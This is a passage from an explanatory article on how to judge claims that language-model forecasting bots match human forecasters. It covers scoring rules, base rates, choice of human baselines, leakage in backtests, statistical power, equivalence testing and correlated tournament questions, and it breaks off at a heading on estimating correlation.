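# Statistical power and leakage in claims that language models forecast well

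## What a forecasting claim says and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that no formula can settle, such as a 10% chance that a company files to go public before March. Tournaments and websites have scored people's forecasts for years. More recently, researchers and start-ups have given the same kind of question to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A forecasting bot usually consists of such a model and software that searches the news, runs the model several times and combines the answers.

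Claims about these bots' forecasting ability have become strong. On 19 November 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". Twelve days later, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten human professionals had again finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, though by a margin too small to distinguish from zero. Both statements can be true, depending on what the scores measure and whom the bots competed against.

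### One question, from forecast to score

The second of those reports comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs regular tournaments for bots. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) analyses an earlier tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. One of the tournament's 297 scored questions was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March 2026. A company files this statement, the form S-1, to start the process of listing its shares.

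Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and bots had an hour and a half to answer each one. Metaculus also entered its own bots, which mostly differed only in the language model they used. Each of these bots searched the news, then had the model write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each possible answer before giving a probability. The bot did this five times and submitted an aggregate of the five probabilities.

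OpenAI did not announce a confidential filing until 8 June (Fortune, 2026), almost three months after the deadline, so the answer was No. A question whose outcome is known is called a *resolved question*, and forecasts on it can be scored.

The two most common scoring rules are the *Brier score* and the *log score*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. OpenAI did not file in time. Suppose one bot had given the filing a 10% probability (the numbers here are invented). Its Brier score would be (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. It gave 90% to No, so its log score would be ln 0.90, or about −0.11. The table adds two other bots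 and shows the scores all three would have received if OpenAI had filed in time.

| Probability given to Yes | Brier, outcome No | Brier, outcome Yes | Log, outcome No | Log, outcome Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |

The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so being wrong at 99.9% scores barely worse than being wrong at 99%. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the score by 2.3 points if the forecast is wrong and raises it by 0.009 if it is right, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity, so Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

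Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected penalty increases by the square of the difference between report and belief. The expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when q = p.

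A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct answer is not proper. For example, if the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who reports the true probability, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the true probability scores better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% report.

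Reports on language models often add two other measures, neither of which is enough to support a claim alone. *Accuracy* is how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so about a tenth of the events given 10% should happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal conclave to show how calibration can mislead. If a forecaster gives each of 100 eligible cardinals a 1% chance and one becomes pope, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. Both the Brier score and the log score correctly rank the second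 forecaster as better, though the Brier scores are close (about 0.0085 against 0.0099 per question).

Published scores also follow different conventions. Some sources sum the squared error over both outcomes, Yes and No, which doubles the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* notes. A 0.30 in one paper may therefore be a 0.15 in another. Other sources flip the sign of the log score and call it a loss, as the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) does. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a "Brier Index" on which higher is better. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, 100% on this index is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

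### Easy questions look like skill

A forecaster who knows only how often events of a certain kind happen, the *base rate* b, always reports b. The squared error is (1 − b)² for the fraction b of events that happen and b² for the rest, so the average is b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty.

So a forecaster who knows equally little about both sets scores five times better on the second. A system with an average Brier score of 0.05 may have learned only that the events in its questions rarely happen, while an average of 0.15 on close elections would be remarkable. Alexander (2026) similarly points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that getting 85% of questions right means little unless one knows how hard the questions were.

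Mixing easy and hard questions does not solve this problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events, and none about the coin flips, averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score (lower is better), because even perfect foresight about the rare events can lower the score on those questions by only 0.0475. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the forecasts are for, and someone worried about rare disasters would probably prefer the first forecaster.

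The usual remedy is to compare forecasters on identical questions. A *paired difference* is one forecaster's score minus another's on the same question, which cancels out much of the question's difficulty. Metaculus's *head-to-head score* is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcome, so zero means equal accuracy. On the OpenAI question, the 10% bot would beat the 30% bot by 100 × ln(0.90/0.70), or about 25 points. The site's *peer score* averages these differences over all the other participants. This removes the effect of question difficulty, but the score then depends on how good the other participants are, so a peer score of 15 among hobbyists' bots is not equivalent to a 15 among the site's human regulars.

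### Better than whom?

Absolute scores mean little, so nearly every interesting claim about forecasting is a comparison. The word "human" in such a claim can refer to very different baselines.

"Beats chance" is the weakest claim. Chance usually means answering 50% on every yes-or-no question, and a forecaster can beat that by knowing only the base rate, so the base rate is a more sensible minimum standard. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, close to the 70% or so that is normal on the site. A program that answered 30% every time, without reading the questions, would have had an average Brier score of about 0.22, better than the 0.25 for chance.

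A *crowd forecast* is much harder to match than the average forecaster. It may be the price on a prediction market, where a 30-cent contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies roughly a 30% chance. It may also be an aggregate such as the Metaculus Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Individual errors partly cancel in an aggregate, so it beats most of the people in it. The Community Prediction has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Matching the crowd is evidence of this level of skill only if the bot did not look up the crowd's number.

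Forecasters with a strong record are a harder comparison than the crowd. Metaculus picks its Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy on the site and the clarity of their written reasoning. *Superforecasters*, a group that Philip Tetlock's work made famous, are people selected for exceptional results in forecasting tournaments. The conditions they work under matter as much as the title, since a team with time to argue is a stronger opponent than the same people working alone. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Not So Fast*, a response from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the matter, objects that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated. The institute concedes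 part of this, listing the age of the human forecasts among the caveats in its announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which can happen because the test was too small to detect a difference. A small test can therefore support a claim to match another forecaster more easily than a claim to beat them, even though it provides little evidence for either.

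"Beats the market" can mean scoring better on average than the market price on the same questions, or it can mean making a profit. A trader can profit without a better average score by betting only on selected questions. Alexander met a founder whose bot had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. If so, the bot found many wrong prices, but its probabilities were not necessarily better than Kalshi's across all questions. The founder did not expect to repeat the result because the easy money had gone. Matching the market can be even weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because a system may rely on the market's own forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system drew level with the market, but its written rationale cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers.

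The two statements from late 2026 now look less opposed. Alexander relied on ForecastBench, which uses superforecasters from 2024 as its human comparison, and on the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that humans and bots enter individually. Wilson compared the combined forecast of ten bots with the combined forecast of ten current professionals. A bot could plausibly match the humans in Alexander's evidence and still do slightly worse than the professionals' combined forecast.

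### Live tests and backtests

The OpenAI question was part of a *live test*, in which the bots' forecasts were recorded before the outcome existed. The alternative is a *backtest*, in which the evaluator already knows the outcomes and has the model forecast them as if from an earlier day, called the *as-of date*. The model is supposed to know nothing from after that date.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, formally require a forecast to depend only on I_t, the information available strictly before the decision time t. In a live test, the forecast can't depend on the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. In a backtest, t is the as-of date, and the evaluator has to make sure the forecast uses only information available before then.

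Researchers accept that burden because backtests are fast. The spring tournament opened in January and Wilson's analysis of it appeared on 2 September, by which time bot makers had newer models to work with. Questions with longer horizons mean a longer wait, and a live test of forecasts about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. With a backtest, researchers can put hundreds of resolved questions to a new model on the day of its release and repeat the test the next day with a different prompt. It is hard to see how anyone trying to improve a system, as opposed to certifying one, could do without backtests.

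*Leakage* is any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the forecast. Suppose somebody backtests the OpenAI question in December 2026 with an as-of date of 1 February. Whether the training data could leak the answer depends on the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which, according to its developer, the training data stop. A model with a cutoff in October 2025 should have read nothing about the matter from 2026. A model with a cutoff in July 2026 may well have read that OpenAI first announced a filing in June, so it could answer from memory. Even the stated cutoff is, in the words of Paleka and colleagues, "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Information can also leak through the inputs. If the bot can search the web and a single article from June gets past the date filter, the model can read the answer. Xu and colleagues call leakage through training data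 *parametric leakage* and leakage through the supplied inputs *feature leakage*.

Skill is one of three possible explanations for a good score. It means that the system weighed the evidence available at the time and gave probabilities that were close to right.

Luck also affects scores, and over a few questions it can favour the worse forecaster. Consider events that each have an 80% chance of happening, with one forecaster who correctly says 80% and another who overconfidently says 99%. The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, and there is about a one-in-three chance that five independent events all happen. Over many questions, the accurate forecaster scores much better. On the Metaculus scale, where a 50% forecast earns zero, the accurate forecaster averages +28 per question and the overconfident one −34.

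The third explanation is leakage. Live tests prevent leakage of the outcome, but they still allow a related shortcut, copying somebody else's forecast, which is why Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots. Adding independent questions reduces the effect of luck but not of leakage, so a backtest with ten thousand contaminated questions will only give a more precise estimate of something other than forecasting skill.

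## How many independent questions are needed

Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take hundreds of questions, even when there is no leakage, the questions are independent, and the better forecaster knows the true probability of every event. This is because a single outcome changes the scores much more than a typical difference in skill does.

### From one question to a sample size

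An event has a true probability q. One forecaster says a and the other says b. Write X for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The second forecaster's Brier score minus the first's is

D = (b − X)² − (a − X)² = b² − a² − 2(b − a)X

The X² terms cancel, so chance enters only through the last term. X has mean q and variance q(1 − q), so the paired difference D has

- a mean of (b − q)² − (a − q)²
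- a standard deviation of 2|b − a|√(q(1 − q))

The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from the mean. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove the same variance formula in *Foresight Arena* for the case where one forecast is an AI system's and the other is a market price.

Two forecasters predict an event that has a 50% chance of happening. The first says 50% and the second says 60%. If the event happens, the second forecaster's score is better by 0.09 (0.16 against 0.25). If it does not, the score is worse by 0.11 (0.36 against 0.25). The second forecaster therefore scores worse by 0.01 on average, while chance moves the difference on a single question by 0.10 in either direction.

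Luck averages out slowly as questions accumulate. The average of D over n independent questions has a *standard error*, or typical distance from the true mean, of SD/√n. In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by luck 5% of the time if the two forecasters were equally good.

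*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true mean were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed average would miss the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For the conventional 80%, the true mean has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, at 2.80 in total. Setting the mean equal to 2.80 × SD/√n and solving for n gives

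n = 7.84 × SD² / mean²

The table applies this to several forecasters who each compete against someone who knows the true probability.

| True probability | Forecast | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 784 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 3,136 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.060 | 282 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.0025 | 0.030 | 1,129 |
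| 10% | 14.3% | 0.0018 | 0.026 | 1,537 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, because the expected penalty shrinks with the square of the error, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to the error.

Detecting an error of a given number of percentage points takes fewer questions for rare events than for events near 50%. But a ten-point error is larger relative to a rare event's probability, and it doubles a probability of 10%. Comparing errors by odds reverses the result. Forecasting 60% for a coin flip multiplies the odds by 1.5. The same change in odds raises a 10% forecast to about 14.3%, and detecting that error takes almost twice as many questions as detecting the error on the coin flip.

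These numbers come from the ratio SD²/mean², which reduces to q(1 − q)/(m − q)², where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts. The forecaster on the same side of the midpoint as the true probability q has the better expected score. With forecasts of 50% and 60%, the test therefore must distinguish a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 55% of the time, and no analysis can do that reliably with many fewer than 784 flips.

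In practice both forecasters make errors, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on whether their errors are similar. If a human says 60% for a coin flip and an AI system says 55%, showing that the AI is better takes 348 questions. If the AI says 45% instead, it is just as accurate, but the test takes 3,136 questions because the midpoint of the two forecasts is much closer to the true probability of 50%.

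Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume events with a 50% chance of happening and forecasts that differ from the market price by 15 points. They calculate that an AI system with a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 questions to show it, and one with an edge of 0.01 needs about 1,400. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for an AI advantage. The two-sided formula gives 441 and 1,764. An edge of 0.02 is large. Under their assumptions, it could mean that the market says 64% and the AI says 49% when the true probability is 50%. When they simulated five AI forecasters over about 350 questions, the best one beat the market by 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, which is not statistically significant.

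### Why both forecasters need the same questions

When a 10% event happens, everyone who called it unlikely gets a bad score, including a forecaster who had the probability exactly right. That forecaster scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Someone who says 20% scores 0.64 or 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the two answer different, independent questions, the variances of their scores (the squared standard deviations) add up to 0.09, and showing who is better takes about 7,056 questions each. If they answer the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, so the variance of the difference drops to 0.0036 and 282 questions are enough.

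Pairing also removes differences in question difficulty, because the part of the expected Brier score that depends only on the question, q(1 − q), is the same for both forecasters and cancels when their scores are subtracted.

Evaluators can estimate the variance of the paired difference from the observed score differences and put it into the formula for n, so they do not need the true probabilities of real events, which nobody knows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this variance in general as the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the scores move together. The paper also includes a term for the randomness in a model's answers. Asking each question several times shrinks this term, but in forecasting this helps only up to a point because each event still happens only once.

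Real forecasts show how much pairing can reduce the variation in score differences. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three language models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. For groups of three different models that had all received the same information, the first and second Brier scores each had a standard deviation of about 0.22 across questions. The difference between the two scores on each question had a standard deviation of 0.051. This is a favourable case for pairing, because forecasts from two unrelated systems would differ more than a group's first and second forecasts.

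The same experiment also shows how noise affects statistical significance. The exchange improved the log score by 0.020 when the three models had the same information and by 0.022 when each had different information. Only the smaller improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.017 against p = 0.18), because the differences varied twice as much when the models had different information. Schneider and Schramm report a *minimum detectable effect* for each condition, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with 80% power. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which was 0.023 with the same information and 0.047 with different information.

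The improvement of 0.020 was significant even though it was smaller than its minimum detectable effect of 0.023, because an observed difference needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true improvement is 0.020, an identical experiment would have a fair chance of missing it.

### A simulation with known probabilities

In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse examined how these problems affect comparisons over a realistic mixture of likely and unlikely events. In each of 1,000 replications, Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and then drew an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and four others reported them with increasing amounts of random noise. Bosse scored all five with the log score and compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one using a paired t-test,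 a standard test of whether an average difference is zero.

Bosse added the noise to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a five-point change in probability changes the odds by a larger factor near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, the forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. At 1, a forecast that should have been 50% would typically be around 27% or 73%.

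Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference between the forecasters, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster had a better average score than the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise did about 24% of the time. If average differences are roughly normally distributed, these rates imply that a test would need about 200 questions to have 80% power to distinguish the noisiest forecaster from the perfect one, and almost 800 for the forecaster with half as much noise.

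Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, got similar results with Brier scores. In simulated contests of 100 questions, with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%, a forecaster who was always about 10 points off beat a perfect one 13% of the time, and one who was about 5 points off did so 27% of the time. When two forecasters were about 10 and 15 points off, the better one won 78% of the time. So the winner of a two-person contest is probably the better forecaster, but winning is much weaker evidence of that than a statistically significant difference in scores.

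In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) cites Bosse's 24% figure when questioning a 2024 study that compared language models with a human crowd on about 30 questions.

Readers of the Metaculus post raised some objections and offered a shortcut that needs only the binomial distribution. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and another always says 55%. The worse forecaster wins whenever more than half of the events happen. The probability of this is 24% with 51 questions and still 8% with 201.

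One commenter asked whether another test would have more power than the t-test. Bosse did not know of one, and the coin-flip calculation suggests that switching tests would gain little. Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated can take fewer questions. Showing that someone who says 60% for coin flips is miscalibrated takes only about 190, because the test has to distinguish 50% from 60% instead of from 55%. But this does not show that anybody else forecasts better.

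The same commenter wondered whether a difference matters if 100 questions are too few to detect it. Bosse answered that being consistently off by about 10 percentage points matters. That seems right for anyone who relies on many forecasts. A claim that AI has caught up with the best humans is also about differences of this size or smaller.

The commenter also doubted that the simulated differences were as large as Bosse thought. Average scores among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus cup differed by about 0.05, which the commenter compared to Bosse's highest noise level. If even top forecasters differ that much, real contests might be easier to decide than the simulated ones. But the observed gaps include luck as well as skill, so they overstate how much the contestants differ in skill.

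### A few questions can dominate a log score

Because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, a few of them can determine which forecaster has the better average. A 2024 methods post by Metaculus describes a bot that gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. The song won, and the bot's peer score on that question was −383. That score alone would lower an average over 100 questions by almost 4 points. The bot was 40th on the bots' leaderboard at the time but first in the head-to-head comparison with the professionals, partly because the professionals had not forecast that question.

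Such scores have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The t-test assumes roughly normal data without major outliers, although this matters less as the number of questions grows. Metaculus therefore checked the t-test against the *bootstrap*, which redraws questions at random from the ones asked, thousands of times, and measures how much the average varies.

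Metaculus expected the bootstrap to give wider intervals than the t-test, but it gave narrower ones. For the bot that missed the music award, the 95% interval for its average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points with the t-test and from −8 to 20 with the bootstrap. For a bot with the equivalent of only five questions, the interval ran from −115 to 130 with the t-test and from −4 to 10 with the bootstrap. Metaculus kept the t-test as its standard method.

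Neither method can account for a rare, large loss that is missing from the sample. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 3% chance, and another gives each 1%. The first has the better expected log score. But there is a 22% chance that none of the events happen, and then the second, overconfident forecaster scores better on every question by the same 0.02. Because the observed differences do not vary, both methods would treat the overconfident forecaster's lead as certain.

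### What a missing difference means

A test with 100 coin-flip questions has a power of about 17% to distinguish the forecaster who says 60% from one who knows the true probabilities. In about 83% of such tests, the evaluator would find no significant difference between the two, even though the first is 10 points off on every question.

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its parity claim on a non-significant difference between the top AI system on ForecastBench and superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-value does not show how large the true gap could be and still fit the data. Metaculus makes this point in its spring analysis, warning that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

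Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes the same point about AI leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine score gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Forecasting tests are usually much smaller, with a few hundred questions at most.

The most useful number for judging a null result is the minimum detectable effect. Few evaluations publish it, but readers can calculate it from a confidence interval for the paired difference:

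1. Take half the width of the interval.
2. Divide by 1.96 for a 95% interval, or by 1.645 for a 90% interval. This gives the standard error.
3. Multiply by 2.8.

The minimum detectable effect is 1.43 times half the width of a 95% interval. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examined whether language models' biases had spread to human forecasters, provides a check. Its 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so half the width is 0.050, the standard error is about 0.0255 and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.071. The paper gives 0.063 because it used a one-sided test, which multiplies the standard error by about 2.5 instead of 2.8.

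The paper also reports 23% power for the effect it observed. That figure adds nothing to the p-value, since both follow from the same ratio of effect to standard error. The minimum detectable effect is more informative because it does not depend on the observed effect. In Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, the interval from −4.87 to 2.37 implies a minimum detectable effect of about 5 points.

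When a paper reports only a difference and its test statistic, dividing the difference by the statistic gives the standard error. Schneider and Schramm found an improvement of 0.022 with a t-statistic of 1.34, which implies a standard error of 0.0164 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.046, close to the 0.047 they report.

Separate error bars for each forecaster are less helpful than a standard error for the difference between them. Lu found a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model, with a standard error of 0.0097, and 0.159 for its smaller o4-mini, with a standard error of 0.0123. If the two models' scores were uncorrelated across questions, the difference of 0.024 would have a standard error of 0.0157 and would not be significant. If the correlation were 0.8, a made-up but plausible figure for two similar models, the standard error would be 0.0074 and the difference would be clearly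 significant. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth unless the evaluator publishes the correlation or the paired differences.

All these calculations use the published standard error. If the evaluator treated related questions as independent, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of questions, and the true minimum detectable effect is larger than the calculated one.

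### How to establish parity

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of parity. Before seeing any results, the evaluator fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still count as parity. The evaluator must then use the data to rule out a larger difference in either direction, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the paired difference to lie entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because there is one test for each direction, and each allows a 5% error. To claim that an AI system is at least as good as the humans, the evaluator only has to rule out that it is worse by more than the margin.

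With this test, a small sample no longer helps anyone who wants to claim parity, because it produces an interval too wide to fit within the margin. A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, if the test is large enough to measure a trivial difference precisely.

The choice of margin needs a justification. According to figures collected by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench and the general public had 0.121. A margin of 0.025 is therefore too wide, because the general public would count as equal to superforecasters. A margin of 0.01 is easier to defend, although a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on every question is only 0.01 worse than a perfect one.

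Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterwards they could choose one that gives the result they want. Metaculus's spring interval lies within 5 points of zero but not within 3, so the same data would count as parity with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point margin.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies equivalence tests to changes in models' behaviour, adapting an earlier method that fixed its bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check the procedure for false positives. The operator of a forecasting tournament could run the same check by entering one bot twice.

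Showing that two forecasters are equally accurate to within some margin takes at least as many questions as detecting a difference of that size. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the margin is 0.01. If the forecasters are equally accurate, an equivalence test needs about 857 questions for 80% power, compared with 784 to detect a true difference of 0.01. If the AI system is worse by 0.005, half the margin, the equivalence test needs about 2,500.

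## Questions that share a cause

In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with clade I mpox, one strain of the mpox virus, before 1 January 2025. The sample sizes calculated so far assume that questions are independent, but these 15 are not. Many of the countries would report cases if the virus spread widely, and most would report none if it stayed contained.

If all 15 questions always resolved the same way, they would carry as much information as the single question of whether any new country would confirm an infection. But predicting which countries will confirm one also takes some skill, so the group carries more information than one question and less than 15 independent ones.

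### Effective sample size

Take a group of m questions on which two forecasters compete. Each paired difference has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent questions, it would be only mσ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

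n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, 300 questions in groups of six with ρ = 0.3 have a design effect of 2.5, so they are equivalent to 120 independent questions. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.016 to 0.026. If an evaluator ignores the groups, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate will find a difference between two equally good forecasters about 21% of the time.

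Asking more questions about the same subjects helps very little. Those 300 questions cover 50 subjects, and asking ten times as many about the same 50 would raise the effective sample size only from 120 to 160. Adding 50 new subjects with six questions each would raise it to 240.

The worst case is a shock that affects every question, such as a war or a financial crisis. The whole test is then one group, so m equals n and the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

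| Correlation between all questions | 100 questions | 300 questions | 10,000 questions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 75 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by reading the questions, reduces 300 questions to 75.

### Why correlated outcomes may not matter

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between paired differences, which can differ greatly from the correlation between outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the 15 countries a 20% chance of confirming mpox and another gives each 40%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.12 for every country that reports no cases and better by 0.28 for every country that confirms one. The comparison depends almost entirely on whether the virus spreads, and in this example the paired differences are as correlated as the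 outcomes.

Now suppose the two forecasters expect the same number of countries to report cases but disagree about which ones. If cases spread widely, this would help the second forecaster on the countries where they gave the higher probability and hurt them on the others, and these effects would largely cancel. The outcomes are just as correlated as before, but the average correlation between paired differences is close to zero.

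Paired differences can also be correlated when the outcomes are not, because one forecaster may make the same mistake repeatedly. In 2024, one of Metaculus's bots gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would cease to be the Democratic candidate for US vice president by 1 October. Its news search had not found that Walz was already the candidate. A bot missing that fact could easily make bad forecasts on many questions about the campaign, even if their outcomes were unrelated.

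The same 300 questions can have a different effective sample size for each pair of forecasters, and nobody can determine it from the list of questions alone.

### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus deals with correlation by giving each question a weight, which is 1 for an independent question and less for one that overlaps with others. A hundred copies of one question would get 1/100 each and together count as one. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets the weight

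w = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

The whole group counts as N × w questions. Setting this equal to the group's effective sample size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives the correlation that the weights imply:

ρ = (1/w − 1) / (N − 1)

For three questions, w is 0.5, so ρ is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

| Questions in group | Weight of each | Weight of group | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
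| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

A lower correlation in larger groups makes sense for thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds usually resolve the same way and distant ones do so less often. But the formula has some odd consequences. A second question adds only 0.06 to the group's total weight, while a third adds 0.44. Metaculus's example of a group of 64 is a basketball championship with one question per team. Only one team can win, so the outcomes have a slightly negative correlation, about −1/63 if the teams are equally strong, and the paired differences are almost uncorrelated. The weights are best seen as a rule of thumb, and Metaculus accepts that reasonable people might choose others.

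Outside such groups, a repeated question gets a weight of 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on, partly because forecasters can by then see what others said the first time. For questions that are similar but not identical, such as those on Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's net favourability ratings, the staff used their judgment to set the weights. About 40% of the questions in the 2024 tournament had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so the average weight was about 0.7.

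The weights change the average scores as well as the error bars. One Metaculus bot rose from 13th to 6th in the September 2024 ranking, largely because weighting counted its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast more than 100 questions. A bot's rank after 100 questions can therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator counts related questions, although these changes don't show that the weighted ranking is the right one.

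To test for significance, Metaculus divides the weighted standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the total weight, instead of the square root of the number of questions. This gives the correct standard error if the questions in each group are as correlated as the weights imply. For example, six related questions weighted for a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.4 questions in the test, but if their correlation is 0.6, they are worth only 1.5 independent questions.

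Metaculus checked this weighted t-test against a weighted bootstrap, which draws each question with a probability proportional to its weight and makes as many draws as the total weight. By then, a bot could share at most 47 weighted questions with the professionals. Neither method found any bot significantly better than the professionals, while the t-test found eight significantly worse and the bootstrap found nine. This agreement suggests that outliers did not drive the results, but it doesn't test how well the methods handle correlations between questions, because both use the same weights and the bootstrap still draws related questions one at a time.

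### Estimating the correlation from the scores

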